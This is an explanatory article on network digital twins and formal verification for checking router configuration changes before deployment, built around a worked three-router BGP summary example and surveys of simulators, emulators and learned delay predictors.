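# Network digital twins and formal verification of configuration changes before deployment

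## What a configuration change does and how it is approved today

A network digital twin is a digital copy of a particular computer network, kept up to date with data from the real one. Engineers can try a change on the copy before making it on the real network. Formal verification, which often works on such a copy, either proves that a stated property holds in every case a mathematical model covers or produces a counterexample, a case in which the property fails. Operators of large networks use both because they change their networks constantly and some of the changes cause failures.

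A network consists of routers, which pass packets of data from link to link until they reach their destination. Engineers control each router through its configuration, a text file that they edit to connect a new customer, for example, or to close a security hole. A bad edit to one router can cut off people far away from it. The figures for how often this happens are mostly people's estimates. In a 2026 survey by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm, respondents attributed 28% of network problems to manual errors (Network World, *Enterprise network teams are falling behind as AI raises the stakes*, 2026). The share may be higher for outages, judging by one engineer's estimate. *Enterprise Network Automation* (McGillicuddy, 2024), a report for EMA, quotes a network engineer at a business services company who blames bad changes for 60 to 70% of the company's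 outages.

### From configuration text to forwarding tables

A configuration can run to thousands of lines. It assigns addresses to the router's interfaces, switches on routing protocols, lists the neighbours to communicate with, and sets policies for which routes to accept and which to pass on. It mostly does not state where a packet for a given address will go, because the router computes this with its neighbours while it runs.

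Routers do this for blocks of addresses, because listing every address separately would take too many entries. An IPv4 address is 32 bits long, and engineers write it as four numbers between 0 and 255. A prefix is a block of addresses that share their first bits. For example, 10.1.0.0/16 contains every address whose first 16 bits are 10.1. The other 16 bits can vary, so the block has 2^16 = 65,536 addresses. A /17 is half that size. A route pairs a prefix with the next router on the way there. If several routes match a packet's destination, the router uses the one with the longest prefix, which is the most specific.

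Some routes come straight from the configuration, but in a large network most come from routing protocols. OSPF and IS-IS find paths inside one organisation's network. Each router floods a description of its links, with a metric for each, to the other routers in its area, so that they all hold the same map. Each router then computes the path with the lowest total metric to every point on the map. BGP routers don't build a map. Instead, each router advertises the prefixes it can reach to its BGP neighbours, with attributes such as the list of networks the route has crossed. The neighbour applies its own policy, which may reject the route or alter its attributes, then ranks the remaining routes for that prefix and normally passes on only the top-ranked one. BGP connects the networks of different organisations, and large operators also use it internally to carry their customers' routes.

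BGP's ranking of routes can depend on the OSPF cost of reaching the next router, so changing that cost can change which route BGP chooses. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) gives this dependence as the reason for computing OSPF paths first when a program predicts routes.

The routing software that does all this is the control plane. It produces the data plane, which consists of the forwarding tables that determine what happens to each packet and the filters that sit beside them. The usual filter is an access control list, an ordered list of rules that permit or deny packets by source address, destination address, protocol and port number. The router applies the first rule that matches, and most routers drop a packet that matches no rule. A broad "permit" placed above a narrow "deny" therefore prevents the "deny" from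 taking effect. Reachability, meaning whether packets of a given kind sent from one place arrive at another, depends on both the routes and these lists, so an access list can drop a packet that has a valid route all the way to its destination.

### A small network and a one-line change

An invented network with three routers and two customer sites is enough to show the mechanics.

```
        C          core router
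       / \
      A   B        aggregation routers
     / \ /
    E   F          customer sites
```

Core router C links to aggregation routers A and B, which collect traffic from customers. A and B have no link to each other. Site E has the prefix 10.1.0.0/17 and links only to A. Site F has 10.1.128.0/17 and links to both A and B. Each site announces only its own prefix, using BGP. C gives A and B only a default route, 0.0.0.0/0, which matches every address and is used when no more specific route matches.

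Router A announces a single summary route to C, 10.1.0.0/16, instead of the two site prefixes it covers. Summaries keep C's table short, and C doesn't have to recalculate every time a customer's link goes down and comes back. A router generates a summary as soon as it has at least one route to a more specific prefix inside the range.

At the same time, the router adds a discard route for the summary to its own forwarding table. This entry drops any packet that matches it, which prevents loops. Suppose a site went offline and its prefix disappeared from A's table. Packets for that site would keep arriving because C has only the summary. Without the discard route, A would use its default route and return them to C, which would send them to A again, and this would repeat until each packet's hop counter ran out.

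Router A's forwarding table then looks like this.

| Destination prefix | What A does with the packet |
|---|---|
| 10.1.0.0/17 | sends it to E |
| 10.1.128.0/17 | sends it to F |
| 10.1.0.0/16 | drops it (discard route) |
| 0.0.0.0/0 | sends it to C |

A packet for 10.1.200.7 matches the last three rows and goes to F, because /17 is the longest of the three prefixes. As long as both sites are up, A's discard route discards nothing, because the two /17s cover the whole /16.

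At present every packet from the core to either site crosses the link between C and A, while the link between C and B carries none of that traffic. An engineer therefore proposes that B announce the same summary, so that C shares the load. In Cisco's syntax the change is one line in the BGP part of B's configuration (255.255.0.0 is another way to write /16):

```
aggregate-address 10.1.0.0 255.255.0.0
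```

B's policy towards C already allows the summary and blocks anything more specific. After the change, C has two BGP routes for the same prefix. BGP selects one route by default, but the operator has enabled an option on C, usually called multipath, that keeps both when they tie on the criteria BGP compares. C then uses equal-cost sharing, choosing a link for each packet based on a hash, a short number computed from the packet's addresses and ports. All packets of one connection therefore take the same link, whereas alternating links packet by packet would deliver them out of order. Over many connections, each link gets roughly half the traffic.

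Calculating where every packet goes reveals a fault in the proposal. The text of an edit gives little idea of how far its effects reach. In the example, the engineer edits B and leaves C alone, yet C's behaviour changes most. The effect can travel much further in a bigger network, because a router that picks a new best route announces it to its neighbours, which may then change their own routes. With OSPF, raising the cost of a single link can reroute traffic between two cities that are both several hops away from it.

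### Testing some cases, proving all of them

Engineers usually check a path by sending packets along it. The standard tool, traceroute, lists the routers that one kind of packet passes through from one starting point. A traceroute from C to 10.1.200.7 shows the path for that packet at that moment, but leaves unchecked any cases that nobody thought to try.

Even a simplified packet header, with two 32-bit addresses, an 8-bit protocol number and two 16-bit ports, has 104 bits. That gives 2^104, or about 2 × 10^31, possible values at each starting point, which is too many to test by sending packets. Formal verification instead reasons about whole sets of packets at once. In the example network, a useful property to check is that every packet C receives for an address in 10.1.0.0/16 reaches the site that has that address. A verifier either confirms this for all 65,536 addresses and every combination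 of the other fields, or returns one packet for which it is false.

Batfish, the open-source tool that Brown and colleagues develop, works this way before deployment. It reads the configurations, computes the routes the control plane would settle on, derives the forwarding tables and checks properties against them. In its original form, it either confirmed that a property held or gave a counterexample, consisting of a concrete packet header and a starting router. Brown and colleagues found that such exhaustive checking takes some getting used to. A simple requirement such as "this host should reach that service" fails because the host could send packets with a forged source address, which the first switch rightly drops. Such counterexamples are correct but useless, and many of them together can hide the one that matters.

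A proof also holds only for its model. If the model interprets a command differently from the real router, the proof does not cover the real network. A forwarding model contains no traffic volumes, so it cannot show whether the link between C and B has room for half the load, which is the purpose of the change in the example. An engineer needs a simulator or measurements to check that.

### Two board reviews and a maintenance window

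Most organisations require paperwork and meetings for a change. Details differ, but *Aether* (2026), by Auge, Betts and colleagues at the equipment maker Cisco and the Swiss network operator Swisscom, describes a common sequence. Applied to the example, it goes roughly as follows.

1. The engineer opens a change request in the company's ticket system and writes down the intent: B should announce 10.1.0.0/16 so that C uses both links.
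2. An impact assessment lists what the change could affect. Here that would be routers B and C, both sites, and the load on the two links from the core.
3. A test plan sets out how to check each critical item on that list, perhaps with a look at C's table for two next hops and a few pings to each site.
4. The change advisory board, the group of people who review and approve changes, reads the intent, the assessment and the plan, and gives initial approval.
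5. The engineer now writes the actual configuration and runs the planned tests on it. If something fails, the engineer revises the change and repeats the tests.
6. The board meets again, this time over the test results and the documentation, and approves deployment or refuses it.
7. The change goes onto the real routers.

The first review takes place before the configuration exists, so the board approves an intended change and a plan for testing it. At the second review, the board has only the evidence that the plan called for. If nobody included a case in step 3, there is no obvious later point at which it would be found, unless a board member happens to think of it. How well boards catch missing cases depends on people as much as on networks, and it matters for deciding which changes need a person's approval at all.

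Steps 5 and 7 take a lot of labour. In conference slides, Cisco (2025) describes the traditional approach as manual testing and reporting in virtual and physical labs. Engineers then deploy the change in a maintenance window, a scheduled period for work on the network. The slides also quote a senior network manager at an international bank who wants a tool that can model the bank's network and predict the effects of a change. Cisco sells such tools, so it had a commercial interest in choosing this quotation.

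### How far practice has moved

Auge and colleagues, who are also presenting a system meant to replace current practice, call the checking of changes "largely manual, fragmented, and error-prone". EMA's survey figures at first seem to contradict them. In January 2024 the firm asked 354 people who work on network automation, or manage those who do, how their organisations check an automated change before making it. Respondents could give more than one answer, and McGillicuddy reports that 57.6% use network modelling software or a digital twin, 51.7% rely on text analysis or manual review, and 43.2% try the change on a testbed of physical or virtual devices. Only 2.5% do no checking.

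Frequency is another matter. Only 10.5% of the organisations check every automated change in advance, and 52.2% check fewer than three quarters of them.

Even these figures may be too high. The sample consists of people involved in automation, and two thirds of them are middle managers or executives. When the same survey asked what share of network management tasks was automated, the average answer was 43.7%, but the average among administrators, engineers and architects was 37%. EMA warns against treating either number as exact. In *Network automation strategies must include change validation*, EMA repeats the 57.6% figure, rounded to 58%, but adds that it believes many of these respondents do not have a true modern digital twin.

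The interviews in the 2024 report support this. A retailer has copied most of its network into a virtual lab, though not at full scale, and runs each change there for a couple of weeks before adopting it. The business services company tests on a small reference network because it lacks the resources to replicate the real one. An engineer at a gaming company has some checks but not enough, and wants to know in advance whether a change will reroute traffic. Telecom operators do not seem much further along. Analysys Mason's *Leveraging digital twins to accelerate autonomous networks* (2026) finds that most of their twins are limited in scope and only weakly integrated into the systems that run the network.

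The popularity of text review also deserves some suspicion. Checking configuration text can catch real mistakes, such as a BGP session that exists on one router and not on its neighbour, but Brown and colleagues point out that it cannot determine where packets will go. B's new line would easily pass such a review because its syntax is valid and the same line already works on A.

Demand for automating change validation is lukewarm. EMA surveyed 352 IT professionals in North America and Europe in 2026, with sponsorship from four vendors (EMA, 2026). Asked which day-to-day tasks they most want to automate, 54.3% chose security response and 26.4% chose change validation and rollback (the return to an earlier configuration), the lowest share of the six tasks that Network World lists. Nearly a third named risk aversion or governance rules as a barrier to automation, and a quarter named lack of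 trust in it. According to Network World's *NetOps teams look to AI to automate Day 2 operations* (2026), some teams do not trust their data enough to let software act on it, and many organisations cannot tolerate the risk of an accidental bad change. These concerns are a sound reason to keep software from changing routers unsupervised, but a weaker reason to forgo a check that runs only on a copy of the network.

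## Choosing and building a digital twin

People use the name "network digital twin" for several kinds of program, each suited to different questions about a change. The most detailed public definition is in *Network Digital Twin (NDT)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), version 13 of a draft from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the research body that works alongside the internet's main standards body, the IETF. The draft defines a digital twin as the digital counterpart of a physical system. The twin captures the system's attributes, behaviour and interactions, and receives data on its performance, maintenance and health throughout its life. A network digital twin is such a counterpart for a data network. The research group has agreed on the draft, but it is not a candidate for an Internet Standard.

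The definition in ITU-T's *Digital twin network* (Recommendation Y.3090, 2022) has more formal standing because ITU-T is the standards arm of the United Nations' telecommunication agency. It describes a digital twin network as a virtual representation of a physical network, used to analyse, diagnose, emulate and control that network. Data, models and interfaces maintain a "real-time interactive mapping" between the two.

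According to Zhou and colleagues, this mapping also separates a twin from an ordinary simulator. They class ns-3, a packet simulator widely used by researchers, as a low-fidelity variant of a twin with no interactive interface to a real network. The distinction depends more on the data supplied than on the program. A student who enters an invented topology into ns-3 is using a simulator, but an operator who loads it every night with its own network's configurations and traffic measurements has something close to a twin.

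How fresh a twin's data must be depends on its use. Zhou and colleagues accept that real-time interaction isn't always necessary, giving the example of a twin that assesses a configuration change in isolation, without live measurements. *Tutorial on Closed-Loop and Application-Aware Digital Twins for Future Wireless Networks* (2026) uses the label L1 for twins with a one-way mapping from the physical network to the virtual one. Checking a change before deployment needs little more than an L1 twin, as long as the copy is complete and recent.

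Vendors also use the name "digital twin" for calculated models, which compute routes and forwarding from configurations without running router software. The Cisco system that Auge and colleagues describe, for example, uses Batfish as part of its twin. This usage is defensible, since Zhou and colleagues themselves list formal verification among the methods for modelling large networks. But a buyer learns very little from the name alone, so it is more useful to ask what the program computes and from which data.

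### Data, models and interfaces

*Tutorial on Closed-Loop and Application-Aware Digital Twins for Future Wireless Networks* describes the three layers of Y.3090, with the physical network at the bottom, the twin in the middle, and the applications that use the twin on top. The twin layer has three domains, for data, models and management. Zhou and colleagues divide the components of a twin in much the same way.

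- The data repository collects and stores configurations, topology, operational state and measurements. Other components read from it and treat it as the single source of truth.
- The models come in two types. Basic models represent the devices and links as they are. Functional models use them to analyse or predict something. In the example network, a basic model would hold routers A, B and C with their links and configurations, and a functional model would calculate how full the link between C and A gets.
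- The management component starts and stops sessions, controls versions and access, and monitors how much computing the models use.

Interfaces connect these components to the network and to applications. On the network side, the draft names existing protocols. SNMP reads counters and status from devices, NETCONF reads and writes configurations, and IPFIX exports records of traffic flows. Routers can also stream measurements continuously, and a collector can subscribe to only the items it needs. Zhou and colleagues advise choosing what data to collect, and how often, to suit the application, because collection uses router resources. On the application side, they suggest an ordinary web interface.

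The tutorial also attributes a "double closed loop" to the ITU-T architecture, and Zhou and colleagues describe a similar pair of loops. In the inner loop, software proposes a solution, the twin evaluates it, and the software revises it until the result is satisfactory. The outer loop applies the solution to the real network and compares measurements with the operator's objectives.

Designs differ on whether the twin may write to the network. In the architecture of *6G Digital Twin Networks* (2022), the twin layer sends control messages to the physical network when needed. *Performance-Oriented Digital Twins for Packet and Optical Networks* (Cabellos and Janz, 2023), an expired IRTF draft, proposes a twin that gives information to the operator's management systems, and only those systems configure routers. This separation seems clearly better for checking changes, because the operator has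 a chance to reject bad advice caused by a bug in the twin, whereas the same bug in a twin with write access could cause an outage.

Zhou and colleagues name five main challenges in building a twin, several of which stem from the network's size. Cloning every device with virtual machines works for a small network, but they consider it too expensive for a large one, which needs mathematical abstraction or machine learning instead. Equipment from different vendors uses different technologies, so a common system is hard to build. The models have to be accurate but flexible enough for several applications. Keeping the twin synchronized with the network in real time is difficult because data takes time to arrive. Security is also a challenge because a repository of a whole network's topology and configuration would be very useful to an attacker. The draft recommends encryption, strict access control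 and isolation from the operational network.

### Four kinds of copy

Which kind of twin to use depends on what the engineer needs to know. The change on router B raises at least four questions, each of which needs a different kind of twin: whether every packet still arrives, whether the link between C and B has enough capacity for its share of the traffic, whether the software on C handles two equal routes as the manual describes, and whether the physical equipment does too.

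| Kind | Question it answers | Scale | Cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated model | Which way does each packet go, and does it arrive? | Whole large networks | Low: ordinary computers | Traffic volumes, bugs in router software, commands the model interprets wrongly |
| Simulator | How full are the links, and how much delay and loss results? | Small networks or short periods for packet simulators; larger for learned predictors | Hours of computing for packet simulators; training data for learned predictors | Errors in the paths and traffic it receives as input, undocumented details of commercial equipment |
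| Emulator | What does the vendor's software do with this configuration? | Part of a network, or a whole data centre at higher cost | Cloud computing by the hour, plus access to the vendors' software | Forwarding chips, realistic speeds, sequences of events that did not occur in the run |
| Laboratory copy | Does the physical equipment behave as expected? | A few devices | Highest: equipment, space and staff | Anything that appears only at full scale |

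Auge and colleagues rank the same four by fidelity, from low or medium for calculated models to highest for physical copies, and in the reverse order by scale. The ranking is a fair rule of thumb, but fidelity also depends on the question, since a program that reproduces routing accurately can still predict delay poorly. An emulator runs the vendor's real code, yet *From Simulation to Deep Learning*, a survey of performance models by Güemes-Palau, Ferriol-Galmés and colleagues (2026), describes emulators as useful for verification but not for predicting performance, unless researchers add queueing models.

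A calculated model is the natural first choice for analyzing forwarding. It takes little compute, so an operator can run it on every change and use heavier tools only for behavior it doesn't cover.

### Simulating load, delay and loss

An engineer can answer some questions about load with arithmetic alone, by adding up the traffic on every path that crosses a link and dividing by the link's capacity. If the two customer sites together receive 800 megabits per second and C sends half of that traffic towards B, a 1-gigabit link from C to B would be 40% full.

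Delay is harder to model because packets wait for one another. Packet simulators such as ns-3 and OMNeT++ reproduce this waiting with a list of events sorted by time. The simulator takes the earliest event, updates the state of the network and adds any events that follow from it. Suppose a 1,500-byte packet reaches C's port towards A. If the link is free, the simulator schedules the end of the transmission 12 microseconds later, the time 12,000 bits take at 1 gigabit per second. If the link is busy, the packet joins the queue, or the simulator drops it if the queue is full. At the end, the simulator's records give each packet's delay, the variation in delay (jitter) and the share of packets lost.

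A simulator's computing work grows with the number of packets. Cabellos and Janz illustrate this with a simulator that took 11 hours to process 4 billion events. A full 1-gigabit link carries about 82,000 maximum-size packets per second, so a network with 50 such links produces about 4 million events per second. At that rate, the simulator takes 11 hours to cover 16 minutes of network activity, which is about 40 times slower than real time.

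Queueing theory avoids the packets altogether. In its simplest formula, the mean time a packet spends at a link, waiting and transmission together, is

T = s / (1 − ρ)

where s is the mean time to send one packet and ρ is the share of the link's capacity in use. With s at 12 microseconds, T is 24 microseconds on a half-full link, 120 at 90% and 1,200 at 99%. The formula explains why a link with seemingly adequate capacity can still be slow. However, it assumes that packets arrive independently at random, while real traffic comes in bursts, and Cabellos and Janz report poor accuracy for queueing theory under realistic traffic. Network calculus, a related method, gives guaranteed upper limits on delay instead of averages. Güemes-Palau and colleagues find in their survey that these limits are often too pessimistic.

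Since 2018, researchers have increasingly turned to neural networks. The best-known family is RouteNet, from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona.

### How RouteNet predicts delay

RouteNet is a graph neural network that keeps a short list of numbers, called a state, for every element of a network and repeatedly updates each state from the states of connected elements. Training sets the parameters of the update functions. The updates must repeat because the elements depend on one another. A flow's delay depends on the queues along its path, and the length of each queue depends on all the flows that cross it.

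*RouteNet-Gauss* (Güemes-Palau, Ferriol-Galmés and colleagues, 2025) describes a version trained on measurements from real equipment. In the example network as it is today, one flow runs from C to site E and another from C to site F. Both pass through the queue at C's port towards A and over the link between C and A, then enter different queues at A.

1. The program gives every flow, queue, router and link a state of 32 numbers. It computes a flow's starting state from the traffic rate, the number of packets per second and the packet size. A link's state comes from its expected load as a percentage of capacity, and the states of queues and routers from the type of device.
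2. It follows each flow along its path, hop by hop. At every hop it combines the flow's state with those of the queue and link there, and it stores the result as a "message" for that hop. By the time the calculation for the flow to F reaches A, the flow's state already reflects the queue at C.
3. It updates every queue from the sum of the messages of all flows that cross it, together with the state of the router that holds it. The queue at C's port towards A receives messages from both flows, which is how the load of one can affect the predicted delay of the other.
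4. It updates each router from the sum of its queues' states, and each link from the queue that feeds it.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 eight times, so that effects spread beyond immediate neighbours.
6. A final function estimates from each hop's message how much data is waiting in that queue. The program converts these estimates into delays and adds them up along the path.

*Ordered Topological Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formula for the last step. For each hop on the path,

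delay = (predicted data in the queue + packet size) / link capacity

and the flow's delay is the sum over its hops. If the prediction is 36,000 bits waiting at C and none at A, a 12,000-bit packet to E takes 48 microseconds at the first 1-gigabit link and 12 at the second, or 60 in total. Packet loss has no such formula behind it. A separate function estimates it directly from the flow's final state.

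RouteNet uses the same functions for every queue, flow and link, so a trained model can run on a topology that was absent from its training data by arranging those functions differently. RouteNet-Gauss also divides time into 100-millisecond windows and carries the states of queues and routers from one window to the next, so it can predict how delay changes as traffic rises and falls.

### How good the predictions are

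Güemes-Palau and colleagues built a testbed to train and test RouteNet-Gauss. It had eight Huawei routers and two switches, which they could rearrange into different topologies of up to eight nodes. They compared the delays they measured with the predictions of RouteNet-Gauss and OMNeT++, using both synthetic traffic and traffic that followed patterns in recorded internet traffic.

| Traffic | Quantity predicted | Error of RouteNet-Gauss | Error of OMNeT++ |
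|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, regular bursts | Mean delay | 2.6% | 53.7% |
| Synthetic, several overlapping burst patterns | Mean delay | 2.3% | 56.1% |
| Recorded patterns | Mean delay | 13.0% | 55.8% |
| Recorded patterns | Delay of the slowest 1% (99th percentile) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Recorded patterns | The same delay, as an absolute error | 270 microseconds | 91 microseconds |
| Recorded patterns | Mean jitter | 12.8% | 9.4% |

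The paper's headline claim of up to 95% less error comes from the synthetic traffic. With recorded patterns, the paper concludes that the two programs perform about equally. Even that may overstate how useful RouteNet-Gauss is to an operator who worries about congestion, because a percentage error gives a lot of weight to the many small delays. In absolute terms, the OMNeT++ simulator was three times closer on the slowest packets. The paper also reports R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for predictions no better than always quoting the average. For mean delay with recorded patterns, OMNeT++ scored 0.94 and RouteNet-Gauss 0.08. OMNeT++ was off by a wide margin for typical packets but followed the rises and falls in delay well.

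RouteNet-Gauss has a much clearer advantage in speed. It took 2.4 seconds for a scenario with 50 million packets, while the fastest simulator in the comparison would need over 1,000 seconds. An engineer could try hundreds of alternatives in the time one simulation takes.

Güemes-Palau and colleagues also tested networks of up to 110 nodes and found errors of 5 to 7%. Their testbed was too small for this, so both the training data and the correct answers came from simulation. The method can therefore reproduce simulated delays in networks much larger than those it trained on, but these tests don't show how accurate it would be on a real network of that size. All the tests used traffic without congestion control, whereas most internet traffic uses TCP, which slows down when it detects congestion. The researchers think they can adapt RouteNet-Gauss to TCP but left this for later. They also expect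 equipment from other manufacturers to require more training data.

A later paper, *M3Net* (2025), reports much larger errors. RouteNet-Fermi, an earlier member of the family, had a mean error in delay of 43.4% on data from a real network with a mixture of steady and bursty traffic. Adding attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each input, cut this to 20.1%. The full M3Net design reached 17.8%, so most of the gain came from attention. Güemes-Palau and colleagues measured an error of 2.9% for their adaptation of RouteNet-Fermi on one synthetic dataset and 34.9% with recorded traffic patterns. Because the results depend so much on the data, an operator has little reason to expect any published figure to hold on its own network without a test there.

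Performance predictors also take the paths of the traffic as input. Auge and colleagues point out that a tool like RouteNet needs one like Batfish to compute the topology and forwarding first. An engineer who skips that step and enters the paths the change is meant to produce will get an estimate for those paths, but the routers may use different ones.

### Running the vendors' own software

A calculated model follows its developers' understanding of how a router behaves, so it can include a bug in the router's software only if the developers know about it. An emulator avoids this problem by running the vendor's own software in virtual machines or containers (lightweight isolated environments that share one computer).

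*CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a large digital twin that Microsoft built for its cloud network. Bugs in router software were a strong reason to build it. According to The Register's *Microsoft reveals network simulator that keeps Azure alive* (2017), they caused about six times as many outages at Microsoft as human errors, which caused 6%. That 6% is not directly comparable with the 28% of network problems that EMA's respondents attributed to manual errors, because *CrystalNet* lists configuration errors separately from human errors.

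CrystalNet loads the production configurations into the vendors' software. Each emulated router has one container that holds its ports and virtual links. The vendor's operating system runs in a second container or a virtual machine and uses those ports as if they were physical. This lets routers from different vendors connect in the same way, and engineers can also attach a real device.

A large network has too many routers to emulate them all for every test, so engineers have to decide where the emulated part ends. At its edge, simple programs replace the outside routers and announce the routes those routers announced in the real network, without reacting to anything that happens in the emulation. The boundary is safe if any reaction from the real outside routers wouldn't have changed the routes they send back in.

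Suppose the engineer in the example network emulates only router B and replaces C with a program that repeats C's default route. B would announce its new summary and the test would show no problem, because it leaves out C, the router whose behaviour changes most. The boundary must therefore include C. If C connects to more core routers, the engineer must also find out whether they would respond to a new announcement from C with different routes of their own. BGP makes this easier to prove in some topologies, because a router normally rejects any route whose list of crossed networks already includes its own. An announcement that leaves the emulated part therefore cannot come back into the same network as a usable route.

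Software can find the boundary automatically. A patent on network emulation, reproduced on uspto.report, claims a system that determines a "safe static boundary" from the topology and a device to emulate. In 2017, emulating the whole of Microsoft's largest data centre cost about $100 an hour, while emulating part of a data centre inside a safe boundary cost about $2. Microsoft ruled out a complete physical copy because of the expense and the difficulty of finding space for it.

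ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, took a different approach after studying its own incidents. Its engineers found that safe boundaries were hard to identify and that emulating only the devices under test missed some effects of a change. Data centres repeat the same arrangement of switches many times, so ByteDance's emulator uses this symmetry to emulate fewer devices while keeping the parts of the network that matter.

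Emulation on its own is still testing, so it can miss faults that don't occur during the run. If two route updates happen to arrive in a harmless order, for example, a fault that needs the opposite order stays hidden. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026) contrasts emulators, which produce routes for one concrete environment, with its verifiers, which use an abstraction that covers every possible environment, such as every set of routes that neighbouring networks might send.

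### Verification without a hand-written model

*Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining emulation with formal verification. The emulator runs the vendors' software until the routes settle. A tool then reads the forwarding tables from the emulated routers, and the verifier checks them for all possible packets, much as it would check tables calculated from a model. The approach is "model-free" only for the control plane, since the verifier still needs a model of how a router applies its tables and filters.

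Researchers, including engineers from Google, interviewed network engineers and drew on their own experience with a large network to find out why operators make so little use of verification. They blame hand-written models of router behaviour, which leave out features, contain mistakes and need constant maintenance as vendors change their software. Interviews can't show how common a complaint is, and Batfish, which relies on such models, had users at more than 50 companies by 2023. But the maintenance problem is real, because every new feature from every vendor creates work for the developers of a calculated model, while an emulator gets the feature with the vendor's next release.

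Model-free verification is slower than using a calculated model and covers fewer cases per run. An emulator has to start every router's software and wait for the routes to settle, and the verifier's proof then applies only to the environment of that run. Checking a different link failure or a different external route requires another run. Model-free verification therefore seems more suitable as a second check for risky changes than as a replacement for calculated models. An operator could run a calculated model on all changes and use the emulator for those that involve a new software version or a feature the model doesn't support.

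Neither method includes the chips that forward packets in a physical router. Faults in these chips, such as an overflowing table or a wrongly programmed entry, show up only on real equipment. A laboratory copy of a few devices remains useful for finding them, particularly before an operator introduces a new type of router or a new software release.

### Radio networks

Mobile networks need a different kind of simulator because their links have no fixed capacity. Güemes-Palau and colleagues exclude these networks from their survey, saying that the methods for wired and wireless networks differ too much to compare.

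A radio simulator first works out how strong each signal is at each place. In open space, doubling the distance from an antenna cuts the received power to a quarter. In a city, buildings block and reflect the signal, so a program may trace many possible paths through a three-dimensional map. The strength of the wanted signal relative to noise and interference then limits the data rate, by Shannon's formula:

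C = B × log₂(1 + SINR)

Here B is the channel width and SINR is the ratio of signal to interference plus noise. With a 20-megahertz channel and an SINR of 15, the limit is 80 megabits per second. If an engineer tilts a neighbouring antenna and the extra interference lowers the SINR to 3, the limit falls to 40. A traffic simulator then divides this capacity among the phones in the area. Any error in the map or in the assumed properties of walls causes errors in the predicted data rates.

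*A Network Digital Twin of a 5G Private Network* (2025) describes a proof of concept based on the elements of the IRTF draft. Its stated aim is to replicate the physical network's traffic precisely. This is less ambitious than predicting coverage after someone moves or tilts an antenna. To show that a twin can predict coverage, an operator would have to predict signal strengths and data rates at many places, make the change, and then measure the actual values in the field.

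*Improving digital twin fidelity for 6G development* (Yamany, 2026) also calls for field measurements, live network data and three-dimensional maps. Yamany is the chief technology officer of VIAVI, which sells test equipment, so he has a commercial interest in more measurement. The advice is still sound, because a radio simulator depends on many assumptions about the surroundings that configuration files don't contain. Before relying on a radio twin for a change, an operator should ask for a comparison with field measurements at its own sites.

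### Taking a snapshot and changing a copy

To build a digital twin of a wired network, operators usually start by collecting a snapshot, which holds the configurations of the whole network at one moment and, where available, its topology and the routes it receives from outside.

1. A program logs in to every router, or uses a protocol such as NETCONF, and saves the running configuration. This can differ from the version in the operator's files if someone made a quick fix on the router and forgot to record it.
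2. The program records which port connects to which. Routers can report their direct neighbours, and an inventory can fill in the gaps.
3. It records the routes that arrive from routers outside the operator's control.
4. It adds the time of collection and stores everything as a read-only version.

In the example network, step 3 is easy to overlook. The routers at sites E and F may belong to the customers, in which case the operator has no access to their configurations. Without the two prefixes they announce, A's calculated table would contain no site prefixes, so A would not generate its summary. The twin would then show both sites as unreachable even before the change.

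Collecting a snapshot also takes time, and the network can change before it finishes. If a link fails after the program has visited some devices but not others, the snapshot combines two states that never existed together. Operators can reduce this risk by collecting quickly and by repeating the collection if the topology changes during it. Snapshots also go out of date, so a check shortly before deployment needs a new one.

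To test the change, the engineer copies the snapshot and edits only the copy.

```
production/                candidate/
  A.cfg                      A.cfg
  B.cfg                      B.cfg    one line added
  C.cfg                      C.cfg
  links                      links
  received-routes            received-routes
```

Auge and colleagues use the same pair of production and candidate snapshots. Cabellos and Janz explain that the two must stay separate because several people or programs may be testing different scenarios at once, and each needs an accurate picture of the live network that the others' experiments haven't altered.

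An edit to the copied configuration has to have the same effect as the commands that will go to the router. On a Cisco router, a new access-list rule without a number goes to the end of the list, where an earlier "permit" can override a new "deny". An engineer editing the text file might instead put the "deny" at the top, where it works, and the check would then pass for a configuration the router won't have. It is safer to have software apply the actual commands to the copy by the router's rules, or to enter them in an emulator.

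With a calculated model, the program works out the tables for each of the two snapshots separately and shows the network before the change and after it has settled. In an emulator, the engineer can start with the production configuration, wait for the routes to settle, and then enter the new line on B while the other routers are running. This takes longer, but it also shows one way the transition could go, including any packets the routers drop for a few seconds while they exchange new routes.

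## Calculating where every packet will go

A calculated model uses the text files in a snapshot to compute where the network would send every possible packet. Batfish does this in four steps.

1. It parses each configuration into a form that is the same for every vendor.
2. It computes the routes that the routers would exchange, round after round, until nothing changes.
3. It builds a graph of the network and labels each edge with the set of packets that can pass along it.
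4. It pushes sets of packets through the graph and records where they end up.

The example network is small enough to do all four by hand, and the result shows what is wrong with the change to router B.

### From text to forwarding tables

Vendors write the same instruction differently, so the parser translates each version into a vendor-neutral record. In the original Batfish, described by Fogel, Fung and colleagues in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, an OSPF cost of 500 on interface I of router N became `OspfCost(N, I, 500)`. B's new line would become a similar record, whichever company made B. The parser has to cover every line that affects routing, because a skipped line could filter out a route.

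Step 2 also uses the links and outside routes in the snapshot. With all links up and the new line on B, the calculation runs like this:

- Round 1: A receives 10.1.0.0/17 from E and 10.1.128.0/17 from F. B receives only 10.1.128.0/17, because it has no link to E. Both receive the default route from C.
- Round 2: A and B each have a route inside 10.1.0.0/16 now, so each generates the summary, adds a discard route to its own table and announces the summary to C.
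- Round 3: C finds that the two summaries tie and keeps both. It has nothing new to send back, since it gives A and B only a default route.
- Round 4: No router has anything new to announce, so the calculation stops.

The final state is a fixed point, meaning that another round would give the same routes. B's forwarding table now looks like this:

| Destination prefix | What B does with the packet |
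|---|---|
| 10.1.128.0/17 | sends it to F |
| 10.1.0.0/16 | drops it (discard route, new) |
| 0.0.0.0/0 | sends it to C |

B has no route to 10.1.0.0/17, but it announces the whole /16 anyway.

Some networks have more than one possible fixed point, which makes step 2 harder. Suppose two border routers both learn a route to 10.0.0.0/8 from outside, and each prefers to send that traffic through the other. In a real network, one router usually learns the route first, and the other sends its traffic through that router. A program that updates both at once never finishes, because each router switches to the other's route and withdraws its own, then switches back when the other's route disappears too.

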